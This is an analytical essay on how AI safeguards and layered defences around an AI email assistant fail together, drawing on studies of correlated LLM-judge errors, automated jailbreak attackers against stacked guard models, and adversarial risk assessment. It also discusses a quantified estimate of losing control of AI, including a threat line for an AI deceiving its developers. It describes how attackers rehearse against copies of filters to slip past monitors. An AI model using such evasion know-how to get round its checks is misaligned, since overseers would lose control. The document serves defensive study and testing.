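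### Why AI safeguards may share weaknesses

The email assistant's input filter may be a language model, and the company might add another to check outgoing messages. It could easily rent both from the developer of the assistant's own model. All three might then be versions of one base model, with the same gaps in what they learned.

Buying from different developers removes only some of this overlap. Ghanem notes that models from separate companies have usually learned from much of the same public text. He asks whether AI systems that write, defend and test software fail together, and says nobody has yet measured this across all three roles. In the web-browsing experiment by Chen and colleagues, attackers succeeded against all seven agents on 27.7 per cent of tasks, nearly as many as the 30.66 per cent on which they beat the most resistant agent.

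*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the errors of nine models from seven families overlapped. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and 100 people had already answered each question. All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 of 1,000 questions. Independent models with the same error rates would be expected to do so on less than one.

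The average phi between two models was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics:

*9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2*

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 votes. The formula suits a majority vote better than a line of barriers, where one refusal is enough to stop an attack, so the 51 shared errors are more relevant here. Some of those errors may reflect ambiguous questions on which people also disagreed. Kohli tried to allow for this and found that it explained only a small part of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy.

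In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models used to judge other models' answers give higher marks to models that make mistakes similar to their own. For example, a Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51 per cent against 41). They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, replacing the model in each barrier with a better one could improve every barrier's rating and still increase the overlap in their mistakes.

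Nobody has settled why the mistakes coincide. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between general language models and a different, cheaper kind of AI judge. Possible explanations include similar training, overly literal reading of the instructions, and disagreement among the human raters, but the data could not distinguish between them.

### A parallel argument about alignment techniques

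Developers also combine several techniques when they try to make a model safe in the first place. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether the main techniques would fail under the same conditions. They begin with ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they always coincide.

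They then consider seven real techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them. In one condition, a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals. In another, checking an answer is barely easier than producing it. The table gives their verdicts.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | Rewards the model for answers that people prefer | 5 |
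| AI feedback (RLAIF) | Uses another AI's ratings, based on written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's answers | 6 |
| AI debate | Has two models argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Finds and alters how a model represents ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Builds a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
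| Iterated amplification | Has a person divide hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results | 2 in the paper's table, 4 in its text |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of these conditions, so using all three adds less protection than using three techniques that fail independently. Debate and representation engineering share only one, which is that the model generalises dangerously from its training. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining those two.

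The analysis rests on judgement rather than experiments, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It gives every condition equal weight, although some may be much more likely than others. Two techniques that could fail under the same condition might still fail on different occasions, so the table shows where to look for dependence but does not measure it.

### Rules and AI judges on the same actions

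Some designers expect barriers to be nearly independent if they work in very different ways. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots, takes its seven layers from five fields, including aviation safety and cryptography. It estimates that about 8 per cent of attacks would get through even if the layers' failures had a correlation of 0.7. But the calculation uses estimated failure rates from the literature, so it tests how sensitive the proposal is to correlation without testing the layers themselves.

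*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) tested the idea directly. It used five checks and 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. The other four were language models acting as judges. Each check saw the same actions, so we can count how often two checks missed the same dangerous action. The table shows two of the pairs.

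| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone, out of 560 | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 59 and 59 | about 6 | 29 |
| Rules and an AI judge | 75 and 59 | about 8 | 7 |

Yang turns these results into a number of equivalent independent layers. For two judges that each miss 59 of 560 actions, the calculation is:

*ln(29/560) / ln(59/560) ≈ 1.32*

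The company would pay for two judges and get the protection of about one and a third. The table counts an action as caught if a check refers it to a human reviewer. When Yang counts referrals as misses, any two judges are worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules combined with any one judge are worth 1.86 to 2.09. The median phi is 0.43 for two judges and 0.01 for the rules and a judge. Once Yang had reliable records of which model had answered, pairs of judges from different companies did no better than pairs from the same company.

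Rating barriers separately can overstate the benefit of improving one of them. Yang added a package of rules for cloud services, which reduced the share of dangerous actions that the rules missed from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent. The package made no difference to a stack that already had three judges, because the judges caught every additional action that the new rules caught.

These results favour combining rules with a model, but they do not establish that the two fail independently. Yang set a statistical test for independence before collecting the new judges' answers, and the rules did not pass it, partly because the sample was too small. The rules also come from Yang's own software, and two of the three sets of actions helped shape them. On the third set, the rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions. On risky code collected by another team, every check missed most cases, and the overlap between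 the rules' misses and a judge's was only about halfway between complete overlap and the level expected if they were independent.

Most importantly for a bow-tie about attacks, nobody was trying to get past the checks. An attacker who knows both the rules and the judge can look for the few actions that both miss.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Yang compares the judges' correlations with those in an earlier study that did use an adaptive attacker. In *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) put seven safeguards around a small, older language model and had an automated attacker try to obtain answers to 100 harmful requests. Yang cites figures from the first version of the study, which reported correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 for all fifteen pairs of safeguards it could measure.

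A revised version of the paper has since changed these results. In the first version, safeguards that did nothing could face exactly the same sequence of attacks, which made their failures look more alike. Alotaibi and colleagues fixed this and repeated the experiments three times. One of the seven safeguards, a separate "guard" model trained to recognise harmful requests, blocked almost everything. Among the other six, phi was now between 0.49 and 0.65.

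The revised study also includes a comparison that the first one lacked. Alotaibi and colleagues ran the attacker several times against the model with no safeguards, and the results of pairs of runs had an average phi of 0.62. The results for different safeguards were therefore about as correlated as the results of repeated runs without safeguards. Most of the correlation came from the requests, some of which were much easier to get answered than others, which is the shared difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described.

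With no safeguards, the attacker succeeded on 74 per cent of attempts. Five of the six weaker safeguards left that figure between 72 and 75 per cent, and the sixth reduced it to 65. A correlation between barriers that block so little is weak evidence about whether good barriers would fail together.

Alotaibi and colleagues also attacked the six weaker safeguards running together, and the attacker succeeded on 57 per cent of attempts. The predicted rate was 47 per cent, the share of requests on which every safeguard had failed when tested alone. Multiplying the attacker's six separate success rates would have given about 14 per cent, because it counts the model's own refusals six times. On a second model that refuses more readily, the attacker succeeded on 6.3 per cent of attempts, compared with a predicted 1.3 per cent.

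The paper attributes the gap to safeguards interfering with one another, but some of it is probably luck. Two of the safeguards blocked none of this attacker's prompts, so interference could not have made them block fewer. Yet the attacker succeeded on 72 per cent of attempts against that pair, when the separate tests predicted 65 per cent. The attacker's search is random, so it may fail on a request in one run and succeed in another, and the prediction counts only requests on which every separate search succeeded. Under either explanation, combining the separate tests overstated how well the set of safeguards worked.

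The guard model was the only strong barrier, with 3 per cent of attacks succeeding against it. When Alotaibi and colleagues used another type of automated attacker, the figure rose to 19 per cent, although that attacker made far fewer attempts. All seven barriers together let through only 2 per cent of attacks, but that result depended heavily on the guard model, whose measured strength varied with the type of attacker. The study covers two older models and single harmful requests, and its figures may not apply to prompt injection or to the newest models.

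### Many attackers against many layers

AI agents could make it cheap to launch thousands of different attacks on one company. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, works out how many layers a defender would need. If each of *n* defences fails with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, one attempt gets past all of them with probability *pⁿ*. The chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is then:

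*L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ*

The term in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power *N* gives the chance that all *N* attempts fail. If three layers each miss 10 per cent of attempts, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 63 per cent. With six such layers, it falls to 0.1 per cent. A million attempts against six layers would bring it back to 63 per cent.

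Extra layers are effective because each one multiplies the attacker's chance by *p*. For small risks, an attacker needs about *L/pⁿ* attempts, which grows exponentially with the number of layers. The table shows that the number of layers a defender needs depends heavily on their quality. The 43 per cent comes from one of Lohn's examples, and 90 per cent is close to how some defences performed against adaptive attackers in tests by Nasr and colleagues.

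| Chance that each layer fails | Extra layers to offset ten times as many attempts | Extra layers to offset a million times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1 | 6 |
| 43 per cent | 3 | 17 |
| 90 per cent | 22 | 132 |

Lohn describes the necessary increases as small. That is fair for the first row and perhaps the second, but no company will add 132 barriers to an email assistant.

Adding layers does not protect against a flaw they all share. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of exploiting such a flaw, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has at least about an 87 per cent chance of success, however many layers the company has. Without the flaw, three independent layers that each miss 10 per cent of attempts would keep that chance under 10 per cent.

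#### Attackers who learn

Lohn also considers attackers who remember what worked, so that once they break a defence they can concentrate on the next one. Such an attacker makes on average *(1 − p)/p* failed attempts at each defence, and *n(1 − p)/p* across all *n* layers, so the total grows only in proportion to the number of layers. Extra layers still help, mainly because each failed attempt is another chance to catch him.

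In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences. Each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of breaking the current defence, and the defender has a 5 per cent chance of noticing the attempt. An average attacker fails 285 times before breaking all 15 defences, and the chance that the defender notices none of these failures is 0.95²⁸⁵, or about one in two million. Lohn concludes that the chance of any attacker succeeding is below 5 per cent.

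This is much too optimistic, because the calculation gives every attacker the average number of attempts. Some will be lucky and need far fewer. At each defence, an attacker is about as likely to break through as to be caught first, so getting past all 15 is roughly like winning 15 coin tosses in a row. The exact chance of winning each round is:

*0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51*

An attacker then has about a one in 22,000 chance of winning 15 times in a row. Out of 100,000 attackers, four or five would succeed on average, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99 per cent. The defender would need 22 layers instead of 15 to keep that chance below 5 per cent. Lohn's broader point holds despite this correction, because doubling the number of attackers would still require only about one more layer.

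The model also assumes that attackers keep their discoveries to themselves, which Lohn justifies by saying that defenders might be listening. That makes sense for rival criminals, but not for one criminal running thousands of AI agents. For example, the sixteen agents that Kurakin and colleagues assigned to each scenario shared notes. If all 100,000 attackers pooled what they learned, they would need about 285 failed attempts in total. Doubling the layers to 30 would raise the total to only 570.

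The outcome would then depend on repairs. If the defender fixed every broken defence each time it caught someone, the group would have to start again and gain little from sharing. A company can change a stolen password in minutes, but a weakness in a rented model may remain until its developer retrains it. An attacker who practises on his own copy of the filter prompts no repairs, since nobody catches him practising.

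### Marking shared causes on the diagram

Barriers on the same line of a bow-tie look independent even when they are not. The conference abstract *Barrier Diagram (bow tie) Quality Issues for Operating Managers* warns that many diagrams break the requirement that barriers be independent, and that an organisation's safety culture or management can weaken barriers normally considered independent. For AI safeguards, the independence test from CCPS and the Energy Institute could leave only one barrier on many lines, so it is more useful to keep all the barriers and mark what they share.

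Fault trees already have a way to do this. According to PTC's *Common Cause Analysis*, a manual for reliability software, the analyst replaces each failure with an OR gate that joins the component's own failure to the shared one. Let *f* be a failure of the input filter alone, *m* a failure of the assistant's model alone, and *s* a weakness they share. An attack gets past both when:

*(f or s) and (m or s)*

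Multiplying out the brackets and removing the redundant combinations leaves *s or (f and m)*. The shared weakness, *s*, is enough by itself to let an attack through, although the line appears to have two barriers.

On a bow-tie, the team can draw *s* as an escalation factor and attach it, under the same name, to every barrier it affects. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, defines common-cause events to cover only potentially significant dependencies that the trees do not already show explicitly, which suggests when to add such a factor. Ghanem's list of six things that AI systems can share provides good labels, and the table applies it to the email assistant.

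| Label | What the barriers share | Example for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training material | The filter and the assistant both learned from text with few examples in one language |
| Model | The same base model | The filter is a smaller version of the assistant's model |
| Developer | Training methods and safety tests | One company built both, and its tests missed the same kind of attack |
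| Tools | Software, settings or instructions | Both rely on one program to extract text from attachments |
| Method | The way of checking | Two language models each give an opinion, and no fixed rule applies |
| Standard | What the check compares against | The filter and the employee follow one policy, which does not mention calendar invitations |

Security teams should add a label to each barrier showing which credentials can disable or change it. If one administrator's password can switch off the filter and edit the list of approved addresses, an attacker who steals only that password can defeat both barriers, even though they share no technology.

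### Testing the barriers as a set

The labels show where barriers might fail together. To measure how often they do, the team can send the same attacks to every barrier, including attacks that an earlier barrier has already blocked. Otherwise, the later barriers are tested only on attacks that earlier ones missed. The team can then divide the number of attacks that passed every barrier by the number predicted by multiplying the barriers' individual failure rates. A ratio near 1 is consistent with independence, and the ratio for Yang's pair of judges was nearly 5.

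Small tests cannot confirm the very low rates that come from multiplying the barriers' failure rates together. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of attacks get through, a team would have to run about 3,000 attacks and see none succeed. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like those in the test.

The team therefore also needs to test the complete set against an adaptive attacker, with the barriers connected as they will be in use. Yang recommends testing the assembled layers, as do Alotaibi and colleagues, but they disagree about how to choose the layers. Yang uses pairwise correlation as a guide to which layers to combine. The first version of the seven-layer study did the same, but the revised version found that its correlations could not distinguish layers that work well together from near-duplicates.

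The test should also include harmless requests. When Alotaibi and colleagues ran all seven safeguards together, the system refused 83 per cent of harmless requests, compared with the 60 per cent predicted from testing each safeguard separately.

Finally, the team can test the barriers as if a shared cause of failure had already occurred. For the email assistant, the team could replace the model with a simple program that obeys every planted instruction, then try to send the customer list to an outside address. If the list gets out, every barrier on that path depended on the model, even if the diagram shows several.

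## Estimating probability when the attacker chooses

Testing the whole set of barriers tells a company how often an attack gets through. To decide where to spend its money, it also needs to know how likely each attack is and how much damage it would do. The standard formula combines all three:

*risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequence*

*P* stands for probability. If the company measures consequences in money, the result is its expected loss, the average loss over many similar years. Risk analysts often call the three factors threat, vulnerability and consequence.

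### Calculating a bow-tie path by path

In a quantified bow-tie, the analyst applies this formula to each path from left to right. She multiplies the chance that the threat occurs by each preventive barrier's probability of failure on demand, which gives the chance that this threat causes the central event. She then multiplies by the same probability for each reactive barrier, and by the loss. This calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently. Here are two paths for the email assistant, with invented figures.

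| Step | Hostile email | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious attempt this year | 50% | 5% |
| Chance that the preventive barriers fail | 10% × 20% = 2% | 40% |
| Chance of the central event | 1% | 2% |
| Chance that the employee approves the message | 30% | 30% |
| Loss if the customer list gets out | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected loss this year | $6,000 | $12,000 |

The total is $18,000, and two-thirds of it comes from the insider, although a hostile email is ten times as likely. A company that could afford one more barrier would put it on the insider's line.

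This is a sensible way to set priorities in a chemical plant, where the causes don't adapt. But an insider who can no longer add files to the shared folder may send a hostile email from home instead. The 50 per cent in the first column would then be too low, and the new barrier would be less useful than it appears in the table.

### When attackers switch routes

Suppose attackers have two routes into a system, one that succeeds 30 per cent of the time and another that succeeds 20 per cent. If half use each route, 25 per cent of attacks succeed. The company then adds a barrier that cuts the first route's success rate to 5 per cent.

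| Attackers' behaviour | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Always evenly split | 25% | 12.5% |
| Always take the better route | 30% | 20% |

If the attackers stay evenly split, the barrier halves their chance of success. If they always take the better route, they move to the second one, and the barrier cuts their chance of success by only a third. Spending more to defend the first route would then achieve nothing, although the formula with a fixed split would still show an improvement.

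Real attackers are probably somewhere in between. A beginner with one copied prompt may keep using it after it stops working. If half the people on the first route switched, 16.25 per cent of attacks would succeed.

Attackers can also choose when to attack. Suppose an email gets past a filter 5 per cent of the time on nine days out of ten, and 60 per cent of the time on the tenth day, when the filter is down for maintenance. An attacker who picks a day at random succeeds 10.5 per cent of the time, while one who waits for the maintenance succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The phrase "given an attack" in the formula does not distinguish between these cases. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) makes this point with a similar example. Estimating the second factor therefore requires knowing how patient the attacker is.

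### The dispute over bioterrorism

Risk analysts have argued about this problem most openly over an assessment of biological terrorism that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed in 2006. DHS used it to rank 28 biological agents by risk. Experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, such as choosing a target, choosing an agent and acquiring it. An event tree combined their estimates, much as it would for a reactor accident. This approach is called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

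The National Research Council reviewed the assessment at DHS's request and published a harsh report in 2008. Its committee objected that terrorists watch the defences and adjust their plans, so the probability that they choose a particular attack "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee also reported mathematical errors and unnecessary complexity, and unanimously advised against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

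Five committee members made the case more simply in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined using the same method before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center and to the choice of aircraft as weapons, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This is not a very good example, because any exact plot is unlikely in advance, and an analyst who adds up all the possible plots can still get a large total. The committee's objection to fixed probabilities is much stronger.

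DHS (2008) replied that the intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims when they gave their estimates. It admitted one mathematical error, which it said had not affected the results. It also criticised the committee's alternatives, in which the terrorist picks whatever does the most harm. It argued that a terrorist group was unlikely to know which choice was worst, since even the US government could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack, and that the harm the group expected to cause was what mattered.

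In *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended using PRA alongside other methods, expecting that no single method would be enough. They saw "no fundamental difference" between estimating the probability of a terrorist's action and estimating probabilities for a natural or engineered system. Brown and Cox wrote their article largely to refute that claim.

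Neither side was neutral. Bennett had managed the DHS assessment, and Ezell had helped write a note on the subject at the department's request. Brown had served on the committee that condemned the assessment, and Parnell, who chaired that committee, had developed one of the proposed replacements. The arguments therefore have to be judged on their merits, and Brown and Cox's main example is simple enough to check.

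#### Two targets and one budget

An attacker can attack only one of two targets, A or B. Both sides know that an attack would have a 30 per cent chance of success at A and a 60 per cent chance at B. A successful attack on an undefended target would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, reducing the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, reducing the deaths at either to 200,000. These defences limit the harm without changing the chance of success. The attacker cares only about success.

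On these facts alone, the attacker attacks B. Without any defence, the expected number of deaths is 600,000. Protecting B heavily reduces it to 60,000, while protecting both targets lightly reduces it only to 120,000, so the defender should put everything into B.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that he learns it would, in which case he attacks B and succeeds. Otherwise he attacks A, which succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The lives saved by each defence are now:

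- **Heavy defence of B:** *0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000*
- **Light defence of both:** *0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 480,000 + 96,000 = 576,000*

Splitting the defence saves 36,000 more lives, because the attacker now sometimes chooses A, where a heavy defence of B is useless. The defender only needs to know that the attacker can learn something before choosing, not what he will learn.

Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can research both targets and chooses A if both attacks would work. The table gives the expected deaths in all three cases.

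| Defence | No research | Research on B only | Research on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| Heavy on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light on both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

They wrongly conclude that the defender's risk is lowest in the last case, on the grounds that an attacker who finds that neither attack would work does not attack. This happens 28 per cent of the time, but every attack he does make succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is 72 per cent, compared with 60 per cent when he can do no research.

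An outsider who practises on his own copy of the email assistant's filter is doing research of this kind. The company may see that the filter catches most hostile emails and conclude that attacks rarely succeed. That estimate would be badly wrong for this attacker, because he sends only emails that have already passed his copy.

#### Can the experts simply reassess?

In a letter about the article, Ezell and Collins repeated that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know. Anyone who takes this view can respond to route-switching simply by reassessing the probabilities after every change in the defences.

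This works for the two routes into a system. Once the first route is down to 5 per cent, the experts can predict that attackers will move to the second, and the formula gives the correct 20 per cent. But the company needs that figure before it buys the barrier, so the experts have to reassess for every combination of defences it is considering. Ten possible barriers make 1,024 combinations. Interviewing experts that many times is impractical, so in practice they would need a rule for how attackers respond, which would make the attack probability an output, as the committee wanted.

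Reassessment doesn't help in the two-target example, because the defences there reduce deaths but not the attacker's chance of success. He cares only about success, so he makes the same choice whatever the defender does. An expert who overlooked the attacker's research, and so wrongly gave B a 100 per cent chance of being the target, would have no reason to change that estimate after a new defence.

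An expert who had anticipated the research could have assigned the right probabilities at the start, 60 per cent to an attack on B and 40 per cent to an attack on A. She would also have had to raise the chance that an attack on B succeeds from 60 to 100 per cent, because the attacker now attacks B only when he knows it will work. With both changes, the standard formula gives exactly Brown and Cox's answer. Their example therefore shows that fixed probabilities can mislead, but not that the formula always fails.

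The expert would also have to be fairly sure that the attacker can investigate B. Splitting the defence is better if she puts the chance above 62.5 per cent, and a heavy defence of B is better if she puts it below that.

In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered the letter by arguing that analysts cannot account for knowledge they do not have. Their best evidence is a second invented example, in which the defender has good records of past attacks but does not know that the attackers came from two groups.

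| Attackers | Success of attack type A | Success of attack type B |
|---|---|---|
| All, as the defender sees them | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Type B works better than type A for both groups, and looks weaker only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the type B attacks. The defender would naturally conclude that type A is the greater danger and strengthen the defences against it. If the new defence pushed everyone towards type B, and each group kept its type B success rate, the overall success rate would rise from 29 to 49 per cent.

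A company could make the same mistake with its own security logs. If skilled attackers have mostly used tampered software tools while beginners have sent hostile emails, the logs will make email look safer than it is. Asking experts to reassess would not help if they worked from the same logs.

#### Attackers who read the assessment

The assessment can also change the risk if the attacker learns of it. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, the defender ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who has seen the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. He chooses the third, so the two attacks ranked most likely now have no chance of happening.

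A less confident attacker might instead choose whichever attack the defender considers most likely to succeed. The defender's ranking would then be right only because the attacker had followed it. A company can reduce this problem by keeping its estimates secret, but an attacker can still observe many of its defences and guess which attacks it was worried about.

### Four ways to model the attacker's choice

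*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (2011) says an analyst can represent a terrorist's decision either as something uncertain to the defender or as a decision the attacker makes. The first three methods below explicitly represent the attacker's decision or knowledge. A Bayesian network does so only if the analyst builds it in.

| Method | What the analyst has to supply | What she gets |
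|---|---|---|
| Attack tree with an optimising attacker | Each step's cost and chance of success; the attacker's budget and the value of the goal to him | The route that he would choose |
| Attacker-defender game | Each side's options, what the outcomes are worth to each side, and who sees what before choosing | The best defence, given the attacker's response |
| Worst case over a range | The range of possible attack probabilities, and the loss under each defence | The defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss |
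| Bayesian network | The variables, the links between them, and a probability for every combination of linked values | Probabilities that change with new evidence |

#### An attack tree in which the attacker optimises

Where an attack tree offers alternatives, the analyst can assume that the attacker takes the one that is best for him, instead of averaging over all of them. This may not be the one most likely to succeed. Suppose a criminal can email the assistant from a new address for $100, with a 5 per cent chance of success, or take over a supplier's mailbox for $30,000, with a 20 per cent chance. If the customer list is worth $100,000 to him, his expected profits are:

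- **New address:** *0.05 × $100,000 − $100 = $4,900*
- **Supplier's mailbox:** *0.2 × $100,000 − $30,000 = −$10,000*

He uses a new address. A state that values the same list at $1 million would take over the mailbox, for an expected gain of $170,000 instead of the $49,900 it would expect from a new address. The defender therefore needs different barriers against the two attackers, even though they want the same list.

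The attacker's choice can also change while the company's defences stay the same. If AI agents reduced the cost of taking over the mailbox to $1,000, the criminal would expect to make $19,000 that way and would switch to it. The method's weakness is that the company has to guess his costs and what the list is worth to him, though it can at least try several values and see whether the answer changes.

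#### Attacker-defender games

In a game, the analyst works out the defender's and the attacker's choices together. Suppose the company can remove a total of 25 percentage points from the two routes that succeed 30 and 20 per cent of the time, divided however it likes. If it removes all 25 from the first route, the attacker moves to the second and succeeds 20 per cent of the time. If it removes 17.5 from the first and 7.5 from the second, both routes succeed 12.5 per cent of the time and the attacker gains nothing by switching.

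This is the best division if every point costs the same. It achieves the 12.5 per cent that the fixed-split calculation wrongly gave for the first barrier. The National Research Council committee proposed a more elaborate three-stage version, in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and chooses an attack, and the defender responds with whatever the investment has made available.

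Game-theoretic models usually require more information than a defender has. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua criticise the common assumption that each side knows the other's goals and beliefs, because terrorists try to hide theirs. Their alternative is designed to support only the defender. She describes her uncertainty about the attacker and derives the probability of an attack from it.

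One of their examples asks whether to put undercover marshals on flights. With the defender's invented values for safety and cost, the marshals are worth having if the chance of an attempted hijacking is above about 31 per cent. To estimate that chance, the analyst imagines many possible attackers. One might value a successful hijacking at 90 points and staying at home at 15. He thinks there is an even chance of marshals, and that he would succeed 20 per cent of the time with them and 80 per cent without. His expected value from attacking is:

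*90 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 45*

He attacks because 45 is more than 15. The analyst repeats this comparison with other plausible values and uses the share of imagined attackers who attack as the attack probability.

The attacker's belief about the marshals depends on how he thinks the defender decides, which in turn depends on what he thinks she believes about him. Rios and Rios Insua stop this chain where the defender runs out of information. There they use a deliberately vague probability and check whether the final decision depends on it. This is more realistic than assuming that everyone knows everything, but they still assume that every attacker calculates his expected value correctly, and real attackers often don't.

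#### Preparing for the worst case

Brown and Cox recommend that the defender list the attack probabilities consistent with what she knows, rather than settle on a single one for each attack, and choose the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. In the two-target example, the probability of an attack on A could be 0, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the attacker's research. The worst expected loss is 342,000 deaths with a heavy defence of B and 144,000 with a light defence of both targets, so the defender should protect both.

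If the attacker has done no research, this caution raises expected deaths from 60,000 to 120,000. The answer also depends on what the defender puts in the list. If she includes every attack she can imagine at its highest probability, she will spread her budget very thinly. DHS made a similar complaint about planning for terrorists who always know how to do the most harm. That complaint is weaker for an AI product, because attackers can often practise on it, whereas a terrorist group can't easily rehearse an epidemic.

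#### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities that describe how each variable depends on the ones that point to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends such networks for judging when an AI model makes cyberattacks unacceptably likely. One variable might be the quality of the malicious code that the model writes, and another the skill of the person using the model. The report, from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, uses phishing as its case study.

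The main attraction is that analysts can start with expert opinion and update it as evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues suggest weighting each expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observed cases. For example, an estimated 20 per cent chance of success, weighted as ten cases, counts as two successes in ten. If five of the next ten real attacks succeed, the combined estimate is seven in twenty, or 35 per cent.

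A network can also represent the hidden groups in Brown and Cox's second example. The analyst would add a variable for the attacker's skill, with arrows to the type of attack and to its success. If both groups switched to type B, the network would then give 49 per cent, compared with 11 per cent without the skill variable.

But somebody has to think of that variable and find data for it, and the network represents attackers switching only if the analyst includes an arrow from the defences to their choice. If experts estimate the probabilities on that arrow, the dispute between Ezell and the National Research Council applies again. The analyst could instead calculate them with one of the other methods, which seems the better use of a network.

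The number of probabilities to estimate also grows quickly. A yes-or-no variable that depends on five other yes-or-no variables needs 32 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, and that security companies may exaggerate threats such as phishing in their reports to increase demand. They propose several checks, including whether a network given only earlier data would have predicted later attacks. Few networks for AI risk could pass that test yet, because there are few incidents to predict.

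### A 12.8 per cent chance of losing control

In June 2026, a quantified bow-tie put the chance that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 11.3 to 14.4 per cent. The left side has six threats, which range from an AI that rapidly improves itself to malicious misuse. Each has two or three preventive barriers. The line for an AI that deceives its developers about its goals, for example, has a 20 per cent threat and three barriers that fail 60, 50 and 45 per cent of the time:

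*0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.027, or 2.7 per cent*

The other five lines contribute between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent each, for a total of about 12.4 per cent. The published figure is slightly higher because it comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time drawing every input at random from a range around its most likely value, such as 15 to 30 per cent for the threat of deception.

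Many of these ranges are guesses. The study's notes often state that no source gives the figure directly and that the range was inferred. Several of the sources are general estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI, and the study then treats its agreement with such estimates as support for the result. Some agreement was likely because the same opinions were used as inputs.

#### Why the interval is so narrow

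The interval is only about three points wide, despite such rough inputs, because the simulation draws each input independently. In a typical run, some inputs are high and others are low, so much of the variation cancels out when the six lines are added. Each line typically varies by 20 to 24 per cent of its average, but the sum varies by only about 9 per cent.

Real errors are unlikely to cancel so neatly. "Scalable alignment techniques" (ways to keep increasingly capable AI systems working towards their developers' goals) are a barrier on three of the six lines. If the study overestimates how well they work, its estimates for all three lines will be too optimistic. An expert who underestimates one threat from AI may well underestimate the others. The table uses the study's own ranges to show how much these shared errors matter.

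| How the inputs vary | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| All inputs independent (published 90% interval) | 11.3–14.4% |
| All six threats at their lowest or highest, barriers unchanged | 8.2–17.9% |
| All inputs rise and fall together (90% interval) | 6.4–23.5% |
| Every input at its lowest or highest | 4.3–30.1% |

The second row comes from the study's own sensitivity analysis and extends well beyond the published interval. The third row is an extreme assumption, but probably no more extreme than complete independence. The study acknowledges that related barrier failures could raise the risk, but still describes its narrow interval as a sign of robustness. The interval is narrow mostly because the study drew the inputs independently.

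Adding the six lines also slightly overstates the total, because it double-counts any future in which two threats both cause the loss of control. If the threats were independent, the correct total would be 11.8 per cent instead of 12.4, which is a small error compared with the others.

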